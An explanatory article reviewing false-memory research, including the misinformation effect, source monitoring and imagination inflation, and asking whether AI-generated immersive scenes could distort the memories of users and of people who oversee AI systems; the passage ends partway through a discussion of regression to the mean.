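# Can AI-generated immersive experiences implant false memories in users and in the people who oversee AI?

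## What counts as a false memory

A false memory is a recollection, felt as one's own, of an event or detail that did not occur or that occurred differently. Psychologists have produced false memories in volunteers with lists of words, leading questions, doctored photographs and, in the past few years, chatbots and images and videos generated by artificial intelligence (AI). AI models can also generate whole scenes for a person to look around in or act in, and these might give any user false memories. This possibility matters especially for people who supervise AI systems, because they often have to judge a system by what they remember of it.

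*Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* (Toglia, Schmuller and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "false memory" to eyewitness research in the early 1990s and to the False Memory Syndrome Foundation, which Peter and Pamela Freyd founded in 1992. About a century earlier, a psychologist named Kirkpatrick had read out words such as "thimble" and "knife" and found that many students later listed "needle" and "fork" as well. Kirkpatrick attributed this to the students thinking of the extra words while listening and then honestly reporting them as part of the list.

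### Remembering as reconstruction

People reconstruct an event each time they remember it, using what they kept of it, general knowledge and whatever they have learned since. Psychologists divide memory into encoding (taking the event in through the senses), storage (keeping the memory over time) and retrieval (recalling or recognising the event), and errors can enter at any stage. A distracted witness encodes fewer of the details that would later help identify the event. The memory fades over months. Haste or a leading question can then change what the person reports at retrieval.

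The psychologist Daniel Schacter sorted memory failures into seven kinds. *Memory Manipulations in Extended Reality* (Bonnail, Tseng and colleagues, 2023) uses these categories to examine how virtual and augmented reality might exploit such failures. Transience (fading with time), absent-mindedness (not paying attention) and blocking (a word on the tip of the tongue) are ways of forgetting. Persistence is the inability to forget an unwanted memory. The other three produce false memories. Misattribution assigns a memory to the wrong source, suggestibility lets new information into a memory, and bias lets present beliefs and moods change how people remember the past.

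Many false memories come from expectation. *Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia entry by Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell, describes a 1981 experiment in which people waited briefly in an office. Many later remembered books, which people expect in an office but which were not there, and failed to remember a skull that was. The standard laboratory task works on the same principle. Volunteers study a list such as "table, sit, legs, couch, desk", in which every word is related to "chair" but "chair" itself is missing. According to Toglia and colleagues, people recall the missing word about half the time and pick it out on a recognition test nearly 80% of the time. Many say they distinctly remember it, as often as they say so of words that were on the list.

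Memory is generally useful despite its errors. Schacter regards these errors as a by-product of a useful process. As *Defending the narrative self* summarises his view, reconstruction draws from past experience what serves present needs. *Why might animals remember*, a paper in comparative psychology, distinguishes reconstruction from unreliability and adds that psychologists may overstate how common memory errors are. Laboratory procedures that reliably induce mistakes are poor evidence of how often people make them elsewhere.

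### Forgetting, lying, believing and remembering

A false memory is an error of commission, in which a person remembers something that did not happen or was not there, unlike ordinary forgetting, which is an error of omission. The two often occur together, because a wrong detail can fill a gap in memory.

Unlike a liar, who knows the account is untrue, a person with a false memory reports it honestly and often with great confidence. Sincerity is therefore no evidence of accuracy. Toglia and colleagues suggest, however, that a half-truth might lead to a false memory once someone believes it.

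False belief is harder to separate from false memory. It means being convinced that something happened without recollecting it. Most people are sure they had a first birthday party, though nobody remembers theirs. A false belief is similar, except that the event did not happen. Researchers who ask loosely worded questions can easily mistake one for the other. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, cites a study in which two-thirds of the participants seemed to remember nonexistent footage of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. When the researchers questioned people more closely, 80% of these apparent memories turned out to be beliefs, which leaves roughly one participant in eight with anything like a recollection. Any published rate of "false memories" therefore depends heavily on how the researchers distinguished memories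 from beliefs.

Belief that an event happened usually comes before memory of it. Scoboria and colleagues proposed a nested structure in which people believe in the events they remember and find the events they believe in plausible, but can find an event plausible without believing it happened, or believe it happened without remembering it. Their participants rated ten possible childhood events for plausibility, belief and memory, and the belief rating was at least as high as the memory rating in 95.7% of cases.

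Some of the remaining few percent reflect nonbelieved memories rather than noise: people vividly recollect something they no longer believe happened. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget remembered a man trying to kidnap him in infancy, and the memory persisted after he learned years later that his nanny had made the story up. Mazzoni and colleagues asked 1,593 undergraduates about such memories, and nearly a quarter reported having one.

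In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012) deliberately produced memories that people retained after they stopped believing them. Twenty participants copied a researcher's simple actions, such as saluting or rubbing the table, in front of a camera. Two days later they watched a recording into which the researchers had spliced actions that the participants had never performed. On an eight-point scale, participants rated their belief in the fake actions at 5.93 on average and their memory of them at 5.78, against 2.20 and 2.33 for actions that the researchers had neither filmed nor suggested. About four hours later the researchers told them which clips were fakes. Belief in the fake actions fell to 2.63, no higher than for the unsuggested actions. Memory fell only to 3.73, still significantly higher than for the unsuggested actions.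 The study is small, and a rating of 3.73 out of eight doesn't indicate a vivid memory, but learning that the clips were fake clearly reduced belief more than memory.

*Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them* (Burnell, Nash and colleagues, 2022) argues that a memory can go on influencing a person, for good or ill, after they stop believing it. It describes a man who remembered a piece of metal flying into his eye during home renovations, but realised the accident had never happened when a doctor found no metal there. Most researchers nevertheless require both recollection and belief before they count a false memory, as *Unringing the bell*, a paper on debriefing participants after false-memory experiments, points out. Some nonbelieved memories are also true, because people can be talked out of things that did happen.

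### How people work out where a memory came from

If remembering is reconstruction, something has to keep it from becoming invention. One of the psychologists who first studied the problem wrote in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* that it may be acceptable to remember a duck or a rabbit, "but there certainly was no elephant". *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the most widely used account of what prevents such inventions, the source monitoring framework.

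Source monitoring is the mostly automatic judgment of where a memory came from, such as perception, imagination, a film or a conversation. The framework's central claim is that memories typically carry no label giving their origin, so people infer it from the features that come to mind. *Monitoring what is real* lists the main kinds: context, such as place and time; sensory detail, such as colour and pitch; meaning and emotion; and traces of mental effort, such as reasoning something out or picturing it. For example, someone who remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it can infer that it probably came from the radio.

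Memories of imagined events tend to contain less sensory and spatial detail than memories of perceived ones, and more traces of the effort of imagining. People therefore take a memory rich in sights and sounds for a real event. They also judge where a memory came from by what is plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* notes that a person may decide a statement came from a left-wing newspaper simply because it fits the paper's politics. Such guesses are usually right, but they fail when the source publishes something uncharacteristic.

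Most of these judgments are quick and unreflective, but people can check more deliberately when a mistake would matter. Johnson and Mitchell give the example of someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then rejects the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town. Errors are more likely when two sources resemble each other, when the person is rushed or distracted, and when the standard for accepting a memory is lax. On this account, true and false memories arise by the same mechanisms. False memories contain less sensory detail on average, but the distributions overlap. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so vividness cannot show whether a particular memory is true.

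Rubo, Messerli and Munsch (2021), in *The human source memory system struggles to distinguish virtual reality and reality*, make a weaker version of the no-label claim. They allow that a memory can come with a source tag, and say that people fall back on inference when the tag is imprecise or missing. Fuzzy trace theory, a rival explanation of false memory, holds that people store an exact trace of what they encountered and a separate trace of its gist. Someone who falsely remembers the word "chair" has the gist of the furniture list but no exact trace of the word. To explain memories of whole invented events, though, researchers have built on source monitoring. Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025), in *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, report Hyman and Kleinknecht's proposal that to form such a memory a person must accept the event as plausible, construct an image or a story of it, and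 then mistake that construction for personal experience. The last step is a source confusion, the general term for an error of source monitoring.

### Three people and a fire

To test these definitions on AI-generated content, suppose a model produces a scene of a warehouse fire and three people encounter it in different ways.

A viewer puts on a headset, mistakes an AI-generated warehouse fire for real footage, and a month later describes it exactly as it looked. The viewer's memory of the display is accurate, even though the viewer holds a false belief about the world and the deception may do a great deal of harm. *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* draws the same distinction with a person who has Alzheimer's disease, who correctly remembers an event from 30 years ago but wrongly believes it happened yesterday. The viewer would have a false memory only if they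 came to recall something they did not experience, such as having stood in the warehouse.

A trainee goes through a virtual fire in a safety drill, knowing that a computer made it, and a year later remembers having seen a real fire. This is a source confusion, and the memory is false even if every detail of the fire is accurate. Rubo and colleagues measured errors of this kind in a small study of 19 people, who confused real animal figurines with versions seen in a headset more often than with versions seen on a monitor.

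Suppose a witness sees a fire at a building whose loading door is open. An investigator later shows the witness an AI-generated reconstruction in which the door is shut, and the witness then remembers a shut door. This is an example of the misinformation effect, in which false post-event information makes a person's memory of a witnessed event less accurate. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1970s. Post-event information is anything, true or false, that a person learns about an event after witnessing it. The witness may well have mistaken a detail of the reconstruction for a detail of the fire. This error is called source confusion, and it is one cause of the misinformation effect.

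The three would need different protection. A label reading "AI-generated" would have protected the viewer. The trainee already knew the experience was artificial and later forgot. A label might have made the witness more cautious, but the witness could accept that the reconstruction was artificial and still remember the door where the reconstruction put it.

### Immersion, presence and oversight

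Virtual reality researchers distinguish immersion from presence. Immersion is how fully a device replaces the user's sensory input, which depends on factors such as the width of the view and whether the picture follows the head. Presence is the user's feeling of being there. *A Separate Reality*, a review from the University of Barcelona's Event Lab, splits presence into the illusion of being in the depicted place and the illusion that the depicted events are really happening. Most people would jump back from a virtual cube falling towards their toes, even though they know for certain that there is no cube.

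Under the review's definition, users always know that the scene is an illusion. They could still misremember it as real, because knowing during the session and remembering afterwards are separate judgments, as the trainee's case illustrates. Presence can also lead people to perceive things that the scene does not contain. In the Event Lab's pilot study of a virtual rock concert, about half of the 20 participants perceived troubling events that the researchers had not programmed, such as audience members staring at them.

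A generated immersive experience is a scene made by an AI model that the user can look around or act in, through a headset, glasses or a screen. The term covers a wide range of immersion, with an explorable world on a laptop at the low end. An overseer is a person who monitors, evaluates, approves, investigates or regulates an AI system. Examples include an engineer who approves an AI agent's next step and an official who interviews staff after an accident.

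The case that generated immersive experiences could implant false memories, and that these could reach overseers, rests on five premises.

1. Content that people meet after an event can alter their memory of it. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, review half a century of experiments that support this.

2. Suggestion can implant memories of whole events that never took place. It does so in a minority of participants, around 30% in the pooled analysis that Loftus and colleagues cite.

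3. AI-made content can do these things too. The evidence here is recent and comes mostly from altered details, such as a smile that an AI tool added to a photograph.

4. Immersion adds to the effect. Bonnail and colleagues consider this likely, but their 48 scenarios of memory manipulation came from workshops with 12 experts, who were imagining future uses and not measuring present ones. If the premise is wrong, AI-made content on an ordinary screen can still distort memory, and headsets make it no worse.

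5. Human oversight of AI depends on memories that such content can reach. This is a claim about how institutions work, which memory experiments cannot settle. Where overseers judge from complete and trustworthy logs, a false memory may mislead them for a while without changing the decision; where they rely on what they or their witnesses recall, it can pass straight into the finding.

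## How later information changes memory of a witnessed event

Experiments support the first premise, that content people encounter after an event can alter their memory of it. In the common design, volunteers watch an event, usually a film or slides of a crime or accident, then receive post-event information, and finally take a memory test on the original event. For some volunteers, the information includes a false detail. A control group receives neutral information, or none, about that detail. The difference between the groups' scores measures the misinformation effect. The false detail can come from a question, a written account, another witness's statement or, in recent experiments, a misleading AI summary.

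### Smashed cars and a stop sign

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Each group of nine students read the same question with a different verb: "smashed", "collided", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted". Average estimates ranged from 40.8 miles per hour for "smashed" to 31.8 for "contacted". The cars' actual speeds affected the estimates much less. For four films of staged crashes at 20, 30, 40 and 40 miles per hour, the average estimates were all between 36 and 40.

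A student unsure whether to answer 30 or 40 mph might let the verb decide without any change in memory. To look for a more lasting effect, Loftus and Palmer showed 150 other students a film containing a four-second pile-up. They asked 50 students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked another 50 the same question with "hit", and asked the rest nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the group not asked about speed.

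The "smashed" group gave higher speeds, and people may infer broken glass from a fast crash, but this explains only part of the difference in how often the groups reported glass. Among students who put the speed between 6 and 10 miles per hour, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group. Loftus and Palmer proposed that people merge what they saw with what they learn later until they cannot tell which detail came from where. The experiment fits that idea but doesn't prove it, because a yes-or-no question cannot distinguish a memory of glass from a guess. Even in the "smashed" group, two-thirds correctly said there had been no glass.

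Four years later, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, tested the effect of later information that directly contradicted a detail of the event. Most of their 1,242 volunteers watched 30 colour slides in which a red Datsun reaches a corner, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. Half saw a stop sign at the corner and half saw a yield sign (the American "give way" sign).

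In the main experiment, 195 students then answered 20 questions. One question asked whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign", or, in a second version, at the yield sign. About half the students read the version that named the sign they had seen, and the rest read the one that named the wrong sign. After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, the students looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen before. The correct sign was chosen by 75% of students who had read the right name and 41% of those who had read the wrong one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

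Part of that 34-point gap arose because the accurate question reminded students of the right sign. A further experiment used different slides and a neutral comparison group. In one slide, for instance, a pedestrian walks past a pair of skis leaning on a tree, but the misleading written account mentions a shovel there. Misled people chose correctly 55.3% of the time, against 70.8% for people whose account left the object out. The effect was smaller, but it appeared with objects other than traffic signs.

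Volunteers might also remember the sign but choose the other one because they think the researchers want it. Psychologists call the cues that prompt this demand characteristics. Loftus and colleagues tested for them with 90 more students. After the memory test, they explained that the questionnaire might have mentioned a stop sign, a yield sign or neither, and asked each student what they had seen and what the questionnaire had mentioned. Only two (12%) of the 17 misled students who had picked the wrong sign now got both answers right. The group is small, but few of these students seem to have remembered the right sign and deliberately chosen the other.

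A last check tested whether people had remembered the sign in the first place. Another 90 people saw the slides and immediately filled in a sketch of the scene. When the sketch showed a car near the corner, which drew attention to the place, 60% of those who had seen a stop sign and 52% of those who had seen a yield sign drew or named it correctly. The rest may have had no memory of the sign for the questionnaire to change, and this became the central difficulty in interpreting the experiments.

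### Four explanations of one wrong answer

A witness who sees a hammer and then reads an account that mentions a screwdriver may later report seeing a screwdriver. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this error.

Suppose a witness sees a hammer, then receives an account that mentions a screwdriver instead. If the witness later remembers a screwdriver, one possible explanation is overwriting, in which the screwdriver permanently replaces the hammer in memory. Loftus favoured this view in the 1970s. Another is blocking, in which the hammer is still stored but the screwdriver comes to mind instead, so a better cue might bring the hammer back. A third is source confusion, in which the witness mistakes the screwdriver in the account for something they saw, whether or not the memory of the hammer survives.

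The remaining explanation is adoption, which involves no damage to memory. The witness never noticed the hammer, or has forgotten it for ordinary reasons, and fills the gap with the only tool anyone has mentioned. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) distinguish some variants, in which the witness remembers reading about the screwdriver, guesses it, or remembers both tools and trusts the account more.

An investigator hears the same wrong report in every case, but the cases call for different responses. No interviewing technique could recover an overwritten memory, whereas careful questioning might overcome blocking or source confusion. A witness who adopts the later information may have only a false belief or be making a sensible guess, without a false memory. Several of these processes can also affect the same witness.

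The 1978 experiments could not show whether later information overwrites the original memory or only blocks access to it, as Loftus and colleagues acknowledged. Failing to retrieve the original memory does not prove it is gone, because an untried cue might still bring it back.

### McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection

In 1985 the psychologists McCloskey and Zaragoza argued that the standard test could not show that memory had changed.

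Suppose 100 controls and 100 misled people all saw a hammer, and 40 in each group remember it. On a test with a choice between a hammer and a screwdriver, the 40 controls who remember choose correctly. The other 60 guess, and 30 of them are right by luck, so the controls score 70%.

Among the misled, 40 people again remember the hammer and choose it. If half of the other 60 adopt the suggestion, those 30 wrongly choose the screwdriver. The last 30 guess, and 15 are right. The misled group scores 55%, 15 points below the controls, although the account has not changed anybody's memory of the hammer.

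In McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test, people choose between the original detail and a new one, here the hammer and a wrench. The screwdriver is not an option, so people who had adopted it must guess, like everyone else who has forgotten the hammer. In each group, 40 people remember the hammer and 30 of the other 60 guess correctly, so both groups score 70%. If the account had damaged memory, the misled group would score lower even on this test. The table also includes a case in which the account makes ten of the 40 forget the hammer.

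| Group of 100 | Remember the hammer | Score when the choice is hammer or screwdriver | Score when the choice is hammer or wrench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 40 | 70% | 70% |
| Misled, no memory changed | 40 | 55% | 70% |
| Misled, ten memories lost | 30 | 47.5% | 65% |

If a share *p* of people remember the detail and a share *a* of the rest adopt the suggestion, adoption alone lowers the standard score by *a*(1 − *p*)/2. The drop is larger when fewer people remember the detail.

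The objection can also explain scores below 50%. If only 20% of people remembered the sign and half the others adopted the suggestion, 40% would choose correctly, close to the 41% in the stop-sign experiment. The sketches are harder to reconcile with the objection. If half the students had still remembered the sign and stuck to it, at least 50% of the misled group would have chosen correctly, even if everyone else had adopted the suggestion. Some students who took in the right sign must therefore have chosen the wrong one. They may have forgotten the right one within 20 minutes or trusted the questionnaire over their own memory, or the question may have damaged that memory.

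McCloskey and Zaragoza ran six experiments with the modified test. Their slides showed a maintenance man repairing a chair in an office, with a hammer, a wrench or a screwdriver depending on the group. *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994) lists the scores, which average 74.5% for controls and 71.5% for misled people. None of the six differences was statistically significant, and McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that nobody had shown that misleading information impairs memory.

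### Whether memory itself changes

Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) soon replied in *The Fate of Memory*. They accepted that the no-impairment hypothesis was plausible but questioned whether the modified test could settle the matter. The last row of the table shows one problem. People who lose a memory still guess correctly half the time, so when ten people in 100 lose it, the score falls by only five points, which a small experiment will easily miss.

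Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, pointed out that some confused people can also pass the modified test, by rejecting the new item. A witness who dimly recalls both a hammer and a screwdriver, and has no idea which was in the slides, can still tell that there was no wrench. To avoid this problem, Tversky and Tuchin asked a yes-or-no question about each item separately.

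Pooling many modest experiments can also reveal a small effect. Payne and colleagues collected 44 comparisons that used the modified test and left room for a difference to appear. Only 14 were individually significant, but across all 44, misled people scored 71.7% and controls 75.8%, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the simple guessing model in the table, this gap means that roughly eight people in 100 lost access to a detail they would otherwise have remembered, or about one in six of those who would have remembered it. The true figure may be lower because, as Payne and colleagues note, researchers may have been reluctant to publish results that ran the other way.

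Significant effects appeared mainly where controls scored well. Controls averaged 81.1% in the comparisons that found an effect and 73.6% in those that did not. This makes sense if later information damages memory, because people must have a memory before it can be damaged. Effects were also more likely when at least a day passed between the event and the test, but controls also scored higher in those experiments, so the two influences are hard to separate.

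The clearest evidence of real impairment comes from testing recall instead of asking people to choose between pictures. In *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments* (1994), Belli, Lindsay and colleagues showed 72 students the maintenance-man slides, then gave them a written account that contradicted two of four critical details. Before the test, the researchers told the students that the account had some details wrong and asked them to write down both versions wherever they remembered two. Students could therefore report both the hammer and the screwdriver, and had no reason to defer to the account. They still recalled the original detail only 36.8% of the time when the account had contradicted it, compared with 47.2% when it had not.

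Guessing was still a possible explanation. Students who have been given a suggested answer may feel less need to guess, and so hit on the right answer by luck less often. Belli and colleagues ran a version with 288 students in which some slides lacked the critical object, which let them measure lucky guesses directly. Guessing rates did not differ between misled and control items. When the students had seen the object, they again recalled it less well if they had been misled than in either of two control conditions. One statistical analysis of this pattern fell just short of the usual threshold and another passed it, so the support is good but not overwhelming.

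Belli and colleagues also observed source confusion directly. They told 77 high school students that the written account included false suggestions, then asked separately what the slides had shown and what the account had mentioned. The students wrote down suggested details 103 times. In 33 of those cases they said they had seen the detail in the slides, even though they could have credited it to the account alone. Usually they said they had read about it as well.

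Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, reran one of the 1978 experiments online, with Loftus as a co-author. Participants watched a car accident made in the video game Grand Theft Auto and, in a second session, read statements attributed to other witnesses. As in 1978, those who read about the wrong traffic sign identified the right one less often. The researchers then repeated the experiment with four answer choices and had people bet points on their confidence, which gave them a reason to report what they really remembered. The effect shrank but did not vanish, so people going along with the suggestion accounts for only part of what the standard test measures.

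In a third experiment, Wiechert and colleagues put the misleading version before the original event, and the misinformation effect disappeared. They take this as evidence against the idea that both details survive intact and people report whichever is more active in memory. They argue that overwriting and blocking fit the result better, but caution that the change of order could itself account for it.

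The largest summary of the field also finds mixed results. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* pools 480 studies published between 1975 and 2025, with 59,079 participants. The average effect is 0.735 standard deviations, which puts the typical misled person below about three-quarters of controls. But results vary between studies by more than the size of the average effect, so the average is a poor guide to any particular situation. The analysis attributes the effect to both memory and strategy, and suggests treating it as a family of related phenomena. Warnings given after the misinformation reduce the effect, as one would expect if it comes partly from misplaced trust.

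In the fifty-year analysis, effects were larger where controls were more accurate. If adoption were the whole explanation, effects would be smaller there, as in the worked example, because when more people remember the original, fewer are left to adopt the later information. The studies differ in too many other ways for this to be conclusive, but it agrees with what Payne and colleagues found on the modified test.

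### What makes the effect stronger

Delay is the best-known influence on how much false information changes memory. In the largest of the 1978 experiments, 648 students saw the Datsun slides, and most took the test between 20 minutes and a week later. Some answered the questionnaire right after the slides, and others just before the test. Among misled students, 46% chose the right sign when the questionnaire came right after the slides, compared with 31.5% when it came just before the test. The usual explanation is that people reject a false detail when they notice that it conflicts with what they remember, and they are less likely to notice once the memory has faded.

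Adoption also explains the pattern, because by the second day students who had read nothing about the sign were choosing at random. Delay therefore makes people's reports worse, but this does not necessarily mean that their memories changed more. Students were usually more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, but those who received the false information late were more confident in their wrong answers. In 1977, however, Dooling and Christiaansen gave people passages about famous figures and found that misinformation did more harm when it came before the delay than after it. Neither they nor Loftus and colleagues could explain why the results differed.

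Repetition also strengthens the effect. In an experiment described in the 2025 review by Loftus and colleagues, Mitchell and Zaragoza showed people a film of a burglary and a police chase, then included false details in their questions either once or three times. People accepted the repeated details more often, and more often still when the repetitions came in different modalities, such as text and sound. The evidence that variety helps is weaker, because researchers who later ran new experiments and pooled old ones found that drawing the misinformation from several sources added nothing beyond repetition.

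Some of the evidence on stress comes from Morgan and colleagues, who studied military personnel after a harsh 30-minute interrogation in a training exercise and gave some of them false information about it. Some came to report that a different person had questioned them, or that the room had contained a weapon or a telephone. Neither their training nor the intensity of the experience protected them. But the timing of stress matters. Stress shortly before an event can improve memory for it, and stress after the event has reduced the misinformation effect.

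The effect of sleep loss also depends on timing. Frenda and colleagues showed people a crime, such as someone breaking into a car, and later gave some of them misinformation about it. Participants who had gone without sleep before seeing the crime formed more false memories. Losing sleep after the crime but recovering before the misinformation did not have a comparable effect. Tired witnesses take in less of an event, so they have less to compare with a false account.

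Alcohol seems to work in the same way. Evans and colleagues showed a video of a bag theft to sober and drunk volunteers and gave them suggestive information a week later, when everyone was sober. Those who had been drunk during the video were more likely to accept it. People who drink after the event and are drunk when they receive the misinformation can be more resistant to it, presumably because they take in less of it. The evidence is mixed here too, since a separate meta-analysis found no significant rise in inaccurate details among people who had been drunk while watching. In a cannabis experiment by Kloft and colleagues, the event took place in virtual reality and a virtual co-witness supplied some of the false details. Intoxicated participants had the highest rates of false memory.

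People may accept false information about an event even when it is obviously wrong. In a 1979 experiment by Loftus, participants resisted a blatant contradiction, and having met one, they also seemed better protected against subtler errors. O'Donnell and Chan (2025), in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, repeated the experiment as a Registered Report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. They could not reproduce either finding. Loftus (2025), in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*, discusses the failed replication and its implication that even glaring errors can get into people's accounts.

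Questioning a witness early does not reliably help either. Thomas, Gordon and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility*, report that earlier research consistently found that people who took a test before the misinformation were more susceptible to it, even though recalling an event ought to strengthen the memory of it. Their own work indicates that an early test can increase or decrease susceptibility, depending on the length of the delay. Averaged over fifty years of studies, testing after the event made no significant difference to susceptibility.

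### Who is susceptible

Young children and older adults are more easily misled than young adults, probably because they have fewer mental resources for checking where a detail came from. Ability also matters within an age group. Zhu and colleagues showed Chinese students slides of crimes, such as a wallet theft, and then gave them false information about what they had seen. Students with higher intelligence test scores were less easily misled, and those with poor perceptual ability were more easily misled.

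Links with personality are less consistent. People who score high on absorption, a tendency to become deeply involved in experiences and to think in images, accept misinformation more readily and embellish it more. Cann and Katz found that people prone to dissociation, a sense of detachment from their own experience, accepted misinformation more often, but found no strong link with any other trait. Other researchers have reported associations with empathy, extraversion and narcissism. In their 2025 review, Loftus and colleagues treat people in general as vulnerable, with these traits affecting only the degree.

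Misinformation can affect even the few people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who recall events in their own lives with unusual accuracy and detail. Patihis and colleagues exposed such people to misinformation and found that these people accepted it as often as ordinary volunteers did. This suggests that they also reconstruct events when they remember them.

Susceptible people are also hard to identify in advance, because someone who errs on one kind of memory task may not err on another. Nichols and Loftus showed volunteers a video of a man handling objects in a house, including a can of Coke, then told some of them that it was a Pepsi. Those who were misled were not especially likely to falsely remember words that were not on a list, or to mistake imagined events for real ones. Other researchers have found similarly weak relationships between these tasks.

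Expert witnesses in court sometimes cite a person's score on the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which measures how far people give way to misleading questions about a short story. If susceptibility varies so much from task to task, a high score may be a poor guide to how the person responded to a different kind of pressure, and a low score doesn't guarantee that their account is reliable.

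## How imagining an event makes it seem remembered

Imagination inflation is the rise in a person's confidence that an event happened after they imagine it. Someone who pictures breaking a window with their hand as a child may become slightly surer that they once did. In the misinformation experiments, people witnessed something and then received a false detail about it, whereas imagination inflation requires neither an original event nor a false statement. The two effects are still related because, as Dudek and Polczyk (2025) point out in *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, people who imagine an event produce their own misleading post-event information. A generated scene might therefore prompt someone to picture an event without asserting that it took place, so a fact-checker would have no false claim to correct.

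### Childhood events and broken toothpicks

Garry, Manning, Loftus and Sherman introduced the standard procedure in 1996. They gave 38 college students a list of 40 childhood events and asked how confident they were that each had happened to them, from 1 ("definitely did not happen") to 8 ("definitely did happen"). Two weeks later, the students imagined four of eight unlikely target events. The researchers then pretended they had lost the questionnaires and asked the students to fill them in again.

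Among target events that students had first rated from 1 to 4, ratings rose for 34% of those they imagined and 25% of those they did not imagine. Most ratings stayed the same. Few jumped to the top of the scale (six of 112 for imagined events and two of 119 for the others).

Researchers can seldom check what happened in someone's childhood, so *Imagination inflation for action events* (Goff and Roediger, 1998) used simple actions in the laboratory instead. Volunteers heard instructions such as "Break the toothpick", then performed some of the actions, imagined performing others and only listened to the rest. In a second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined performing various actions one, three or five times. Finally, they had to pick out the actions from the first session and say whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one.

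The more often people imagined an action in the second session, the more often they wrongly remembered performing it in the first. This happened with actions they had only heard about and with actions that had not come up in the first session.

The error extends to strange actions. Thomas and Loftus (2002), in *Creating bizarre false memories through imagination*, had 210 people perform or imagine ordinary actions, such as flipping a coin, and odd ones, such as sitting on dice. False memories again became more common with repeated imagining. *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?* describes a similar experiment on a campus walk. Two weeks after the walk, people who had imagined an action just once falsely remembered it being performed, whether it was familiar or bizarre and whether they had pictured themselves or the experimenter doing it.

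Repetition seems to matter less for childhood events. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* lists three studies that varied how many times people imagined an event, up to five, and none found significant inflation. Imagined and performed laboratory actions may be easier to confuse because they share a setting and a list of instructions, leaving few clues to tell them apart.

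### Familiarity and sensory detail

Researchers explain imagination inflation in two main ways. One is that picturing an event makes it come to mind more easily the next time, so it feels familiar. Someone who reads "got stuck in a tree" on the second questionnaire attributes this familiarity to childhood instead of to the recent exercise, even if no image of a tree comes to mind.

The other explanation is source confusion, in which the person later mistakes imagined details, such as the feel of the bark or a parent's voice, for things they perceived.

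The familiarity explanation can be tested by varying the delay before the posttest. In *Imagination inflation with posttest delays*, Manning reasoned that people who forget imagining an event can no longer correctly explain why it feels familiar, so inflation should be larger when they remember less of what they imagined.

Other experiments suggest that sensory detail helps make imagined events seem remembered. Devitt et al. (2016) studied a related error, in which people mistake a mixture of details from different memories for a single real event. Brief imagining made this error more common, and people rated the resulting false memories as similar in quality to their authentic ones. *Neural Evidence That Vivid Imagining Can Lead to False Remembering* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which volunteers pictured an object for each word they read. Later they sometimes claimed to have seen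 photographs of objects they had only pictured. Two parietal regions had responded more strongly to the words for those objects, which fits the idea that more vivid mental images are easier to mistake for things people have actually seen.

People may form a mental picture of an event without deliberately imagining it. *Tracing the emergence of prediction-based false memory* (Bulatova, Mubarak and Fukuda, 2026) summarises earlier work in which people who predicted an event came to have a visual memory of it, even when a different event immediately proved them wrong.

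In 2005 Sharman and colleagues tried to counter both mechanisms. People tend to recall old events as if watching from outside, so the researchers had some participants imagine the events through their own eyes, which makes the images less like old memories. Other participants first judged how plausible the same events were, which gave them another reason for finding the events familiar. Only the two measures together prevented imagination inflation.

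Dudek and Polczyk later found a similar pattern. When the researchers did not manipulate people's trust in their own memory, ratings of imagined events rose by 1.15 points with neither measure, 0.63 with one and 0.40 with both. Only the difference between neither and both was significant. The measures did not help people whom the researchers had led to doubt their memory. These results suggest that familiarity and source confusion both contribute. *Imagination and Memory*, a 2000 review, also found evidence for both and described the main mechanism as unsettled.

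### Would the ratings have risen anyway?

In 2001 Pezdek and Eddy argued that imagination inflation was a statistical artefact caused by regression to the mean. A rating reflects a person's settled view and also passing influences, such as mood or carelessness. When researchers select the lowest ratings, many of them are low partly because of passing influences, so they tend to be higher the next time even if nothing happens in between.

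Suppose 90 people have the same stable belief about whether they ever got stuck in a tree, equivalent to a 3 on the scale. On any day, a third of them answer 2, a third answer 3 and a third answer 4, regardless of their earlier answers. The table shows their second ratings if nobody imagines the event, and if imagining it adds half a point to every answer.

| First rating | People | Average second rating without imagining | Average second rating if imagining adds half a point |
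|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 3 (up 1) | 3.5 (up 1.5) |
| 3 | 30 | 3 (no change) | 3.5 (up 0.5) |
| 4 | 30 | 3 (down 1) | 3.5 (down 0.5) |

The people who first answered 2 seem to have gained a full point of confidence without imagining anything, although nobody's view has changed. Researchers who looked only at them, with no comparison group, would report a large effect.

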